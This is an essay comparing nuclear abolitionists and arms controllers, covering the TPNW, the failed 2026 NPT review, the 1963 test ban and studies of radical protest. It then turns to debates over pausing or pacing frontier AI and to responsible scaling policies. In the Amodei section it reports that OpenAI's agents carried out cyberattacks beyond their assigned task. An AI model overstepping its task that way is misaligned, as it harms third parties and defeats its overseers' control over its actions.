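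The United States was concerned from the start about how a ban might affect its alliances. In October 2016 it sent NATO members a paper urging them to vote against negotiating a ban, on the grounds that it could interfere with nuclear planning and with the movement of nuclear-armed forces through allied territory. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, but the American defence secretary, James Mattis, reportedly warned that signing could harm defence cooperation. Sweden decided in 2019 not to sign and joined NATO in 2024.

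No NATO country has joined the treaty. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands observed the first meeting of its members in 2022, but the Netherlands did not return in 2023, and the other three had stopped attending by 2025. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the most likely reason. If so, the allies lost interest in the treaty as they came to value American protection more, which an advocate of the step-by-step approach would have predicted.

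Public opinion is the most encouraging evidence for the treaty's supporters. In survey experiments, Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog asked 1,333 people in Japan and 1,219 in the United States whether they wanted their country to join. They randomly assigned participants to read only a description of the treaty, or to also read arguments against it or learn that other people opposed it. Among those who read only the description, about 75% of the Japanese and 65% of the Americans were in favour. The opposing messages could lower support, so it would probably fall if a government campaigned against the treaty. Support for the Nuclear Freeze was similarly soft.

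Measured support for the treaty also depends on how the question is asked. Michal Onderco and colleagues asked people in the Netherlands about joining under different conditions, and found that many wanted their country to join together with its allies or the nuclear powers rather than alone. A majority that supports the treaty's goal may therefore not want its own country to go first. British voters drew a similar distinction in the 1980s.

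### The objections and the replies

France, Britain and the United States object that the treaty has no adequate system for checking compliance. Its "competent international authority" still doesn't exist. States without nuclear weapons must keep the inspections they had already accepted when the treaty came into force, but the treaty doesn't require the more intrusive kind that helps inspectors look for secret sites. Its supporters answer that the countries at the negotiating conference had no warheads, so they could not sensibly have written rules for dismantling them. This is a good answer about declared warheads, but it doesn't address hidden ones, which are the main worry about a disarmed world. Before taking its last submarine off patrol, a government would want to know how inspectors planned to look for hidden warheads.

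In September 2026 the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) described continuing talks among TPNW members about how to verify elimination, including the technology and kind of institution they would need. Much of this work is the same as the fourth step in the table, so TPNW members and advocates of the step-by-step approach could do it together.

Critics also feared that the ban would damage the NPT by splitting its members or giving them an alternative to it. No state has left the NPT for the ban. Three NPT conferences in a row have failed, but the first failure came in 2015, before the ban existed, when members disagreed about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and members argued about Iran in 2026. The ban may have worsened relations among NPT members, but there is little sign that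 it caused any of these failures.

The most serious political objection is that a campaign based on shame works only on governments that have to listen to their citizens. A British bank may answer letters from campaigners, and a Dutch parliament can instruct its ministers to attend a conference, but nobody can organise a march on a missile base in North Korea. E. P. Thompson faced the same problem in the 1980s when he tried to mobilise citizens on both sides of the Iron Curtain.

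Supporters reply that the pressure can come from other governments as well as from citizens. Kazakhstan belongs to the treaty even though it is a military ally of Russia. In 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit", though they didn't name Russia. That November the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia and China, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners credit the treaty for the wording. But China and India had their own reasons to want Russia to stop, and Russia kept making threats.

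The objection also assumes that the pressure works on democracies, but so far it barely has. The United States, Britain and France are all replacing their nuclear weapons. Their adversaries have gained little from the ban, partly because it has achieved little.

### The NPT conference of 2026

The NPT's members met in New York for four weeks, until 22 May. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four versions of a final document. He did not put the fourth to the members because he could see that it would not pass.

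Successive drafts lost much of the step-by-step programme. The first draft called for a successor to New START and a halt to the production of bomb material, and criticised the growth and modernisation of arsenals. It also mentioned no-first-use policies and expressed concern about new arrangements for basing nuclear weapons in allied countries. By the fourth draft, all of this was gone or much weaker. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared the last drafts and wrote in InDepthNews that even the second-to-last version had lost "virtually every meaningful disarmament commitment".

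"Virtually every" is a slight exaggeration, since the fourth version still supported the test ban, verification and Article VI, and still mentioned the TPNW. IPS, a news agency, noted that it also addressed the human and environmental effects of nuclear tests. But the sections that expanded covered crisis hotlines, contacts between armed forces and ways to avoid misunderstandings, most of them familiar from Thomas Schelling's work on arms control. The conference still could not agree, even after moving from disarmament toward arms control.

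The immediate dispute was over Iran. Early drafts had a long passage on its failure to account for nuclear material and on the attacks on its nuclear plants. By the end, this had shrunk to one paragraph in brackets, which diplomats use to mark unsettled text, with a line that Iran could never seek a nuclear weapon. The American delegate said his government would have accepted the fourth version, and accused Iran of holding the others "hostage". Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country and that the Western powers were breaking their own duty to disarm. In Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for undermining the treaty.

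Both accounts may be accurate, because Iran could block the document and the nuclear powers had already removed most of the reasons for other states to fight for it. Flatoff and Kimball report that Viet called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". The treaty remains in force, and its members will not review it again until 2031.

### The TPNW's first review

Six months later Viet returned to New York to represent Vietnam at the first review conference of the TPNW, held from 30 November to 4 December. He urged the treaty's members to recruit more states through regional groups and to put science and survivors' testimony at the centre of their case, according to VietnamPlus's *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Vietnam belongs to both treaties and sees no conflict between them, which was also the general view at the conference.

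allAfrica reported at the opening that the treaty had 75 states parties and 26 signatories that had not yet ratified it. Together they are a majority of the world's countries. But at least 47 of the 122 states that voted for the text in 2017 have not become parties. The treaty reached the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force in October 2020 and has added 25 since, about four a year. At that rate, the current signatories would take more than six years to ratify.

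The members were working on a plan for the next five years, to follow the 50 actions they had agreed in Vienna in 2022. Some of this work can go ahead even if no nuclear-armed state ever joins the treaty. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs, are trying to set up an international fund to help victims and clean up contaminated land, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference*.

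The speakers offered little support for arms control as a permanent arrangement. Melissa Parke, ICAN's director, said there was "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability". The conference president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said it "defies credibility" to think that states can keep nuclear weapons for ever and never use them. He is right if the annual risk of use stays constant, however small, but not necessarily if it keeps falling.

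In Jiji Press' *Chair of Nuke Ban Treaty Review Demands Political Leadership*, Mabhongo also argued that South Africa's history shows disarmament is achievable. South Africa had six bombs, no nuclear-armed neighbour and a government about to give up power, so its example is a better guide to dismantling a small arsenal than to persuading Russia or Pakistan to disarm. He thought disarmament lacked "the political will of leaders", and asked countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons to recognise that deterrence encourages proliferation. He named Japan, which had declined even to send an observer, Jiji Press reported.

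## Did the two camps help or hinder each other?

Abolitionists and arms controllers draw on many of the same supporters and lobby the same governments, so each camp affects what the other can achieve. They may help each other, since a demand for abolition can make a test ban look reasonable, and mass protest puts governments under pressure that negotiators can't supply. But they may also hinder each other. Opponents can use the most radical campaigners to discredit everyone who wants restraint, and a treaty that arms controllers celebrate may persuade the public to stop worrying. The 1963 test ban and its aftermath give some support to both accounts.

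### Fallout and the test ban

In 1954 American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and by 1959 strontium-90, a product of the explosions, was showing up in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a nationwide scare. People could object to contaminated milk for their children without having an opinion about deterrence.

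The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), formed in 1957, turned this alarm into a demand to end testing. It lobbied politicians and bought newspaper advertisements, including one that showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." Late in 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium on tests. Other campaigners broke the law, including Albert Bigelow, who set out to sail a boat into the American test zone in the Pacific. The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, writes that SANE and the more radical Committee for Non-violent Action deliberately divided the work, partly to avoid competing and partly because their leaders hoped to achieve more that way.

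This did not protect SANE from its enemies. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd charged that communists had infiltrated it. SANE responded by barring communists from membership and revoking the charter of its New York committee. The chemist Linus Pauling and several other directors resigned, and the student branch broke away. As the second account predicts, opponents had used SANE's radicals to damage it, but Boyer finds that protest in the wider movement picked up after the split. Women Strike for Peace, founded in 1961, soon brought out 50,000 women in sixty cities, and in February 1962 some 5,000 students came to Washington, where a few of them met Kennedy's national security adviser.

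SANE also kept its access to the White House. History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored* describes Kennedy as "rattled" by the protests, and notes that he waited eight months after the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests before doing the same. In November 1962 Kennedy asked Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, to assure Khrushchev that he wanted a treaty. Cousins went back and forth between the two leaders, and the following spring he persuaded Kennedy to give a conciliatory speech, which Kennedy delivered in June. In July American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

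The protests don't fully explain the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, Kennedy worried about how many other countries might get the bomb, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. American opposition to testing also rose or fell as relations with Moscow improved or worsened, so public opinion followed diplomacy as well as influencing it. And the public's main grievance was one the governments could settle. They could detect most tests above ground without inspecting each other's territory, but a dispute over how many inspections to allow had blocked a ban on underground tests.

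### What the treaty cost and what it left out

Kennedy still had to get the treaty through the Senate. Cousins helped to organise a citizens' committee that recruited business, church and union leaders to speak for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their support on four conditions, which became known as safeguards:

- an extensive programme of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories
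- readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly
- better means of detecting Soviet violations

Kennedy promised all four in a letter to Senate leaders, and on 24 September the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19. Obama made a similar bargain over New START almost fifty years later.

Boyer points out that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and that some of the later ones were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the earlier period included a moratorium of almost three years. But testing did increase, from 27 American tests a year between 1953 and 1958 to about 45 a year between 1964 and 1968, according to the government's published list.

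The MIT physicist Bernard Feld later called the Partial Test Ban Treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". He was right that it reduced fallout. Calling it a disaster is fair only if it replaced something better, and a full ban was not available in the summer of 1963. Without the treaty, the superpowers would probably have gone on testing above ground. It could still have done harm by reducing public interest in a full ban in later years.

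### Why people stopped worrying

In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

Boyer attributes this decline to things that had changed since the years of protest. Treaties gave an appearance of progress. Tests had moved underground, out of sight, and the government was promoting nuclear power as a source of cheap energy. Nuclear strategy had become a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence reassured people that the weapons would never be used. Then the Vietnam War drew the attention of activists and everyone else. Boyer doubts that the influence of weapons manufacturers or a psychological need to deny the danger can explain the decline, because both were also present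 in the years of protest.

The decline began before the major American escalation in Vietnam in February 1965. The Student Peace Union had disbanded almost a year earlier. But the war helps explain why the movement didn't recover. In a 1969 poll, 63% of Americans listed Vietnam among the country's most important problems and 2% listed nuclear war. The agenda for SANE's July 1966 board meeting was about Vietnam and related matters except for the ninth item, which covered disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

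The best evidence that the treaty itself drew people away comes from Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a radical group that recruited many young disarmament campaigners. In a 1963 manifesto, SDS cited the test ban as a sign that Kennedy's officials wanted to avoid nuclear war and could manage the danger. This success for arms control persuaded SDS to leave the subject to the government and concentrate on American interventions in poorer countries. SDS had other reasons too. It disliked SANE's cautious style, and its organisers in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared more about rubbish collection than about the arms race.

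The danger itself may also have fallen. Boyer accepts that the decline of fear had "a certain rational basis", because the superpowers were getting on better after 1963. If so, better relations partly caused both the treaty and the movement's decline. The polls can't separate these causes, because the Cuban crisis, the thaw and the treaty all came between 1959 and 1965. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning.

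Even so, the timing and the SDS manifesto suggest that the treaty made it harder to organise for a full test ban. Campaigners had told people to worry about fallout, and the treaty ended most of it. The treaty would have done less harm to a campaign about the arms race itself, but such a campaign would probably have attracted fewer people.

### Did protest restrain governments?

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the world disarmament movement, gives the protesters much more credit, arguing that mass movements did more than deterrence or diplomacy to stop governments from building and using nuclear weapons. In *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (Wittner 2009), he describes three waves of protest, in the late 1940s, around 1960 and around 1980. He attributes the test ban "in large part" to the second wave and Reagan's turn toward disarmament to the third.

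His best evidence is about the use of nuclear weapons rather than their number. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, even though North Vietnam had none to retaliate with. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson on national security, recalled that a president who used the bomb could not have hoped for "understanding and support from his own countrymen". In 1956 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, complained that the bomb had acquired "a bad name" that inhibited the United States from using it.

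However, Lodge was writing a year before SANE existed. The bomb's bad reputation may have owed more to Hiroshima and fallout than to organised campaigns, although earlier campaigners had helped to publicise both. Deterrence could also have helped to keep the United States from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, because North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies.

Wittner's thesis explains arms reductions less well. The first wave ended without an agreement because, as he acknowledges, the growing Cold War persuaded officials that restraint was impractical. He lists Reagan's "zero option" for missiles in Europe among the results of the Freeze votes of 1982, but Reagan had proposed it in 1981. The deepest American cuts came in the early 1990s and under George W. Bush, when there was no mass movement against nuclear weapons, though the protests of the 1980s may have made those cuts easier.

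Meyer makes the smaller claim that the movements worked "sometimes, somewhat, for a while". In his account, protest grows when experts disagree and those on the losing side ask the public for help. Officials respond with negotiations or softer language, people conclude that someone is dealing with the problem, and the movement shrinks. Protest is therefore partly a result of policy changes as well as a cause of them. Meyer also thinks arms control has protected the arms race from popular movements, though he expects any future disarmament would need arms control's methods of negotiation and verification.

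Since politicians rarely admit that protesters influenced them, he looks for policy changes that are hard to explain any other way. He counts it as a partial success if a government builds fewer weapons than it planned. This standard is more realistic than judging every movement by its most ambitious demand. But planners often ask for more than they expect to get, so some cuts to their plans would have happened anyway.

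The campaign against missile defences around 1970 fits his account well. Some opponents thought the defences threatened deterrence, while others hoped to end the arms race. They could lobby together without settling that difference. The ABM Treaty of 1972 gave the arms controllers most of what they wanted, but Meyer notes that peace activists could not easily boast about a treaty that helped preserve mutual deterrence.

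### Radical goals and radical tactics

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations in the 1950s and 1960s. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites his work as evidence that radicals help moderates, because the moderate groups raised more money as others became more militant. But donations might have risen anyway as more people came to care about civil rights.

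Experiments can rule out that kind of explanation. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one in which 1,116 Americans read about animal rights groups and one in which 1,656 read about climate groups. Each person read about a group whose goals and tactics the researchers varied, then about a second, moderate group whose description was always the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within a year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. The table shows average support for the second group.

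| First group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate goals, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical goals, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate goals, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical goals, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Averaged over both kinds of goal, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the first experiment, on animal rights, and by 3.8 points in the second. Both effects are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics also lowered support for the radical group by 0.95 points, four times what the moderates gained. Radical goals lowered it more, by 1.93 points, and had no reliable effect on support for the moderates.

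Most nuclear abolitionists have radical goals but use peaceful tactics, so the second row of the table is closest to their case. Support for the moderates was slightly higher in that row than in the first, but the difference in each experiment is small enough to be due to chance. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that demanding abolition, by itself, makes arms control more popular. They are more relevant to Bertrand Russell's Committee of 100, or to the activists who hit missiles with hammers in later decades.

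Even the finding about tactics is uncertain. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading about two groups in quick succession may exaggerate the contrast between them. A larger experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, asked 8,001 French people about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists and for climate policies, made people less willing to join the movement, and did not benefit a moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement.

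*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, also reports mixed results. A radical flank raised support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but in an American one with 455 its only effect was to lower support for the radicals. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from a real campaign, using surveys of people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found effects in both directions and concluded that radicals are more likely to harm moderates if they use violence.

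Moderates can also influence the effect. An Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, *They're going too far*, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by distancing themselves from radicals. SANE tried something similar in 1960 and lost Pauling and its student branch, a kind of loss that an experiment on the public doesn't measure.

These studies measure what people think of activist groups shortly after reading or hearing about them. They don't show whether a senator will vote for a treaty or whether Moscow will sign it. The contrast between radicals and moderates also depends on the public seeing two separate groups. In 1983 the Labour Party put unilateral disarmament and negotiation in the same manifesto, so voters who liked the moderate policy could not vote for it without also voting for the radical one.

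## Who wants to stop frontier AI, and who wants to regulate its growth?

In 2023 people who wanted to regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) rather than halt it could cite Anthropic's written promise to stop if it lacked the safeguards that a dangerous model required. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. By that autumn its chief executive was asking for a slower pace, and supporters of a worldwide pause were arguing among themselves about whether one company should stop while its rivals carried on.

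### What the halt camp would stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has the most detailed plan for stopping frontier AI. Its leaders think an AI system much more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 20 times that. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor their use. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would let people build a dangerous model without exceeding the limit.

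The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 asks for much less. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. They could agree on it partly because it doesn't specify how to enforce the ban or at what point a company should stop. A developer could keep training larger models and claim that none was superintelligent yet.

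| Proposal | What would stop | Until when | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that would get round the limit | Development can go ahead safely | A treaty led by Washington and Beijing, with inspection of chips |
| PauseAI US | Frontier AI development | It is safe to proceed | An international treaty, won by grassroots campaigning |
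| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence only | Scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily | Federal regulations are in place (for the temporary pause) | American law |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill's pause depends on Congress, not China, so the United States might stop alone. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, has called for an indefinite moratorium.

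The camp also disagrees about how to treat people who work for the developers. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, says she called one safety researcher who joined Anthropic "a sellout". She thinks nobody can be serious about safety and work there. Her movement is still small. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In April police arrested a man for throwing a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

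### How a scaling policy works

A responsible scaling policy, the kind of rule that contained Anthropic's promise, originally had four steps:

1. The developer names a capability that would make its present safeguards inadequate. One example is giving serious help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for that capability at set intervals, with a margin so that the warning comes early.
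3. It says in advance what safeguards such a model would need, such as filters on its answers and better protection against theft.
4. If a model has the capability and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer pauses until they are.

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. In May 2025, it could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the weapons threshold. It had stronger filters and security ready, so it applied them and released the model without a pause.

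The second and fourth steps are the most fragile. In the second, testers can miss a capability because they didn't find the right way to bring it out. The fourth requires a developer to act against its own commercial interest when a rival may be about to release a similar model.

### Were these policies "pauses done right"?

In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that scaling policies were "pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and might as well ask developers to adopt that condition as a rule. He acknowledged that researchers could test whether a model was capable of something dangerous but not yet whether a capable model was safe. His plan assumed that they would learn to do so.

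Two other well-known supporters were more guarded. Paul Christiano, whose organisation had helped develop the idea, wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation and that an enforced worldwide pause would reduce the risk further. He supported the policies because he thought they could provide most of the benefit and make regulation more likely. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately, but he was less sure a partial pause would help.

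Critics answered that the pause campaigners had been quite specific. An open letter that March had asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The critics also thought that tests would find only the problems somebody had thought of. Several made a version of the legitimation charge, arguing that a scaling policy implies it is safe to build larger models until a test detects a danger. One critic was not confident that the risk of extinction from a tenfold increase in computing power was below 1%, and pointed out that a 1% risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Hubinger shared part of this worry, since he too feared that governments might accept policies that looked adequate but weren't.

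The critics turned out to be right about the fourth step. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the danger of other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The second version, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it promised to publish safety plans and risk reports instead. Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, said that nobody had ever intended to promise a pause regardless of what others did. His account fits the 2024 exception but is hard to reconcile with the 2023 wording.

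Anthropic's reason for the change is valid, because a pause by the most careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead. But this was equally true in 2023, when supporters offered these policies as an alternative to a general pause.

### What the law requires

Governments have turned parts of the scaling policies into law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks, and allows the European Commission to have a model withdrawn from the European market. None of these laws requires a company to stop training when its model reaches a specified capability.

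A company that publishes a framework may not follow it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its scaling policy as a separate document. He expects a company less interested in safety could satisfy a reporting requirement without changing much. He still supports such requirements because the risk reports developers have published often contain embarrassing and alarming information.

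### Pacing the frontier

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he had asked for so little until then. He said safety advocates had supported measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports because policymakers could not yet see what AI would become. "These are not enough," he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible."

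A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, and on 12 September Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, though he expected progress to still seem fast. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

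Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies and governments in democracies would agree on standards and limits on the pace of development, and those governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, replied that Amodei was right.

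On 30 November Amodei published a second essay with five principles for American legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the most advanced models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, possibly for 60 to 90 days.
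- The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

The last principle would turn the fourth step of a scaling policy into law. Because the law would also bind its American competitors, a company that paused would not fall behind them. This would remove much of the reason Anthropic had for dropping its own pledge. The law would not bind China, so Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. He believes this would protect the American lead while companies take more care.

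In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposed stopping or pausing, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles without waiting for a law. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. It also plans to try a 14-day waiting period, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

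If every new model has to wait before it can help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however fast training becomes. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26, which is hardly a limit at all. Even a 90-day wait would not limit how much better each generation is than the last. Andrew Yoon, of the safety group CivAI, similarly complained that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

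A law regulating the pace of AI development also needs a way to measure that pace. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested using how well its base models predict text.

### Responses to the second essay

Those who want to halt frontier AI were not satisfied. Casar replied the same night, according to Common Dreams, that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as his bill with Sanders would do. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that regulators can't judge models one by one, because nobody knows how to reliably measure how dangerous a model may become. They said companies would continue as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

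This repeats the legitimation charge, which can also be made against Amodei's fifth principle, since somebody has to decide whether safeguards have kept up. But his plan would let the government refuse approval, which no outsider could do under the policies of 2023. Whether the government would ever refuse depends on who writes the thresholds.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, liked the essay but distrusted Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, he said the company had lobbied for only one federal bill. This was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law, and that he will make the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested that somebody write the bill Amodei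 describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

Both companies had made a firm promise about evaluators, and Mowshowitz finds that what they are doing is useful but less than they announced. The companies have let evaluators in but have not given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Should one company stop alone?

People who would all welcome a worldwide pause argued sharply that autumn over whether to stop unilaterally. The blogger Scott Alexander, who is widely read among AI safety researchers, attacked what he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He meant the view that companies worried about AI must stop whether or not others do, that their worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if its rivals race on. He complained that it came "with no plan for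 what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

According to Mowshowitz, who replied at length on 2 November, Alexander favours the worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. He therefore wants to protect Plan C, in which the more careful companies keep their lead and use it to make their systems safe before the others catch up. He thinks that telling those companies to stop, and their best people to leave, would ruin Plan C and make Plan A only slightly more likely, if at all.

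The strength of this argument depends on how likely one thinks humanity is to survive a race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a worldwide pause is 10% if the leading company carries on and 20% if it stops, and that humanity has a 95% chance of surviving AI under a pause. Suppose also that if the company stops and no pause follows, the chance of survival is five percentage points lower than it would have been with that company still in the lead. Stopping then improves humanity's chances only if the chance of surviving a race with the company in the lead is below 55%. Two people can therefore agree about all of these effects and still disagree about stopping.

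| | Expects a race to end well | Expects a race to end badly |
|---|---|---|
| Survival in a race with the careful company in the lead | 75% | 10% |
| Overall survival if the company carries on | 77% | 18.5% |
| Overall survival if it stops | 75% | 23% |

Alexander is closer to the first column. He estimated a 25% overall risk of catastrophe and at least a 90% chance that a really good version of Plan C would work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a company with a lead of 6 to 12 months to solve the problem alone. MIRI's leaders would put themselves in the second column or lower.

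Mowshowitz agrees that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that much of the hope of survival therefore lies in Plan C. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that the world should prepare for both plans, though perhaps not every person or group in it. But he thinks Alexander conflates the whole industry stopping with a few more people quitting. He says people who leave a company and explain why "obviously" help raise the alarm, and that on the margin this may even help Plan C. He also thinks that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, and that saying someone else would have built it is no defence.

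In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a company stop its capabilities work, move the staff to safety and products, and start again if nobody follows. This should set Plan C back much less, since the company keeps its people and can rejoin the race. Alexander would prefer the careful companies to agree on a pause among themselves. Irving doubts that this is easier, because each company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

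At the end of November, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a moral objection to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argued that it amounts in practice to the cruder view that America should win the race and dominate. Under both, people who think they are the good side should get the most powerful technology first. Everyone thinks they are the good side, so such a rule helps the wrong people as much as the right ones.

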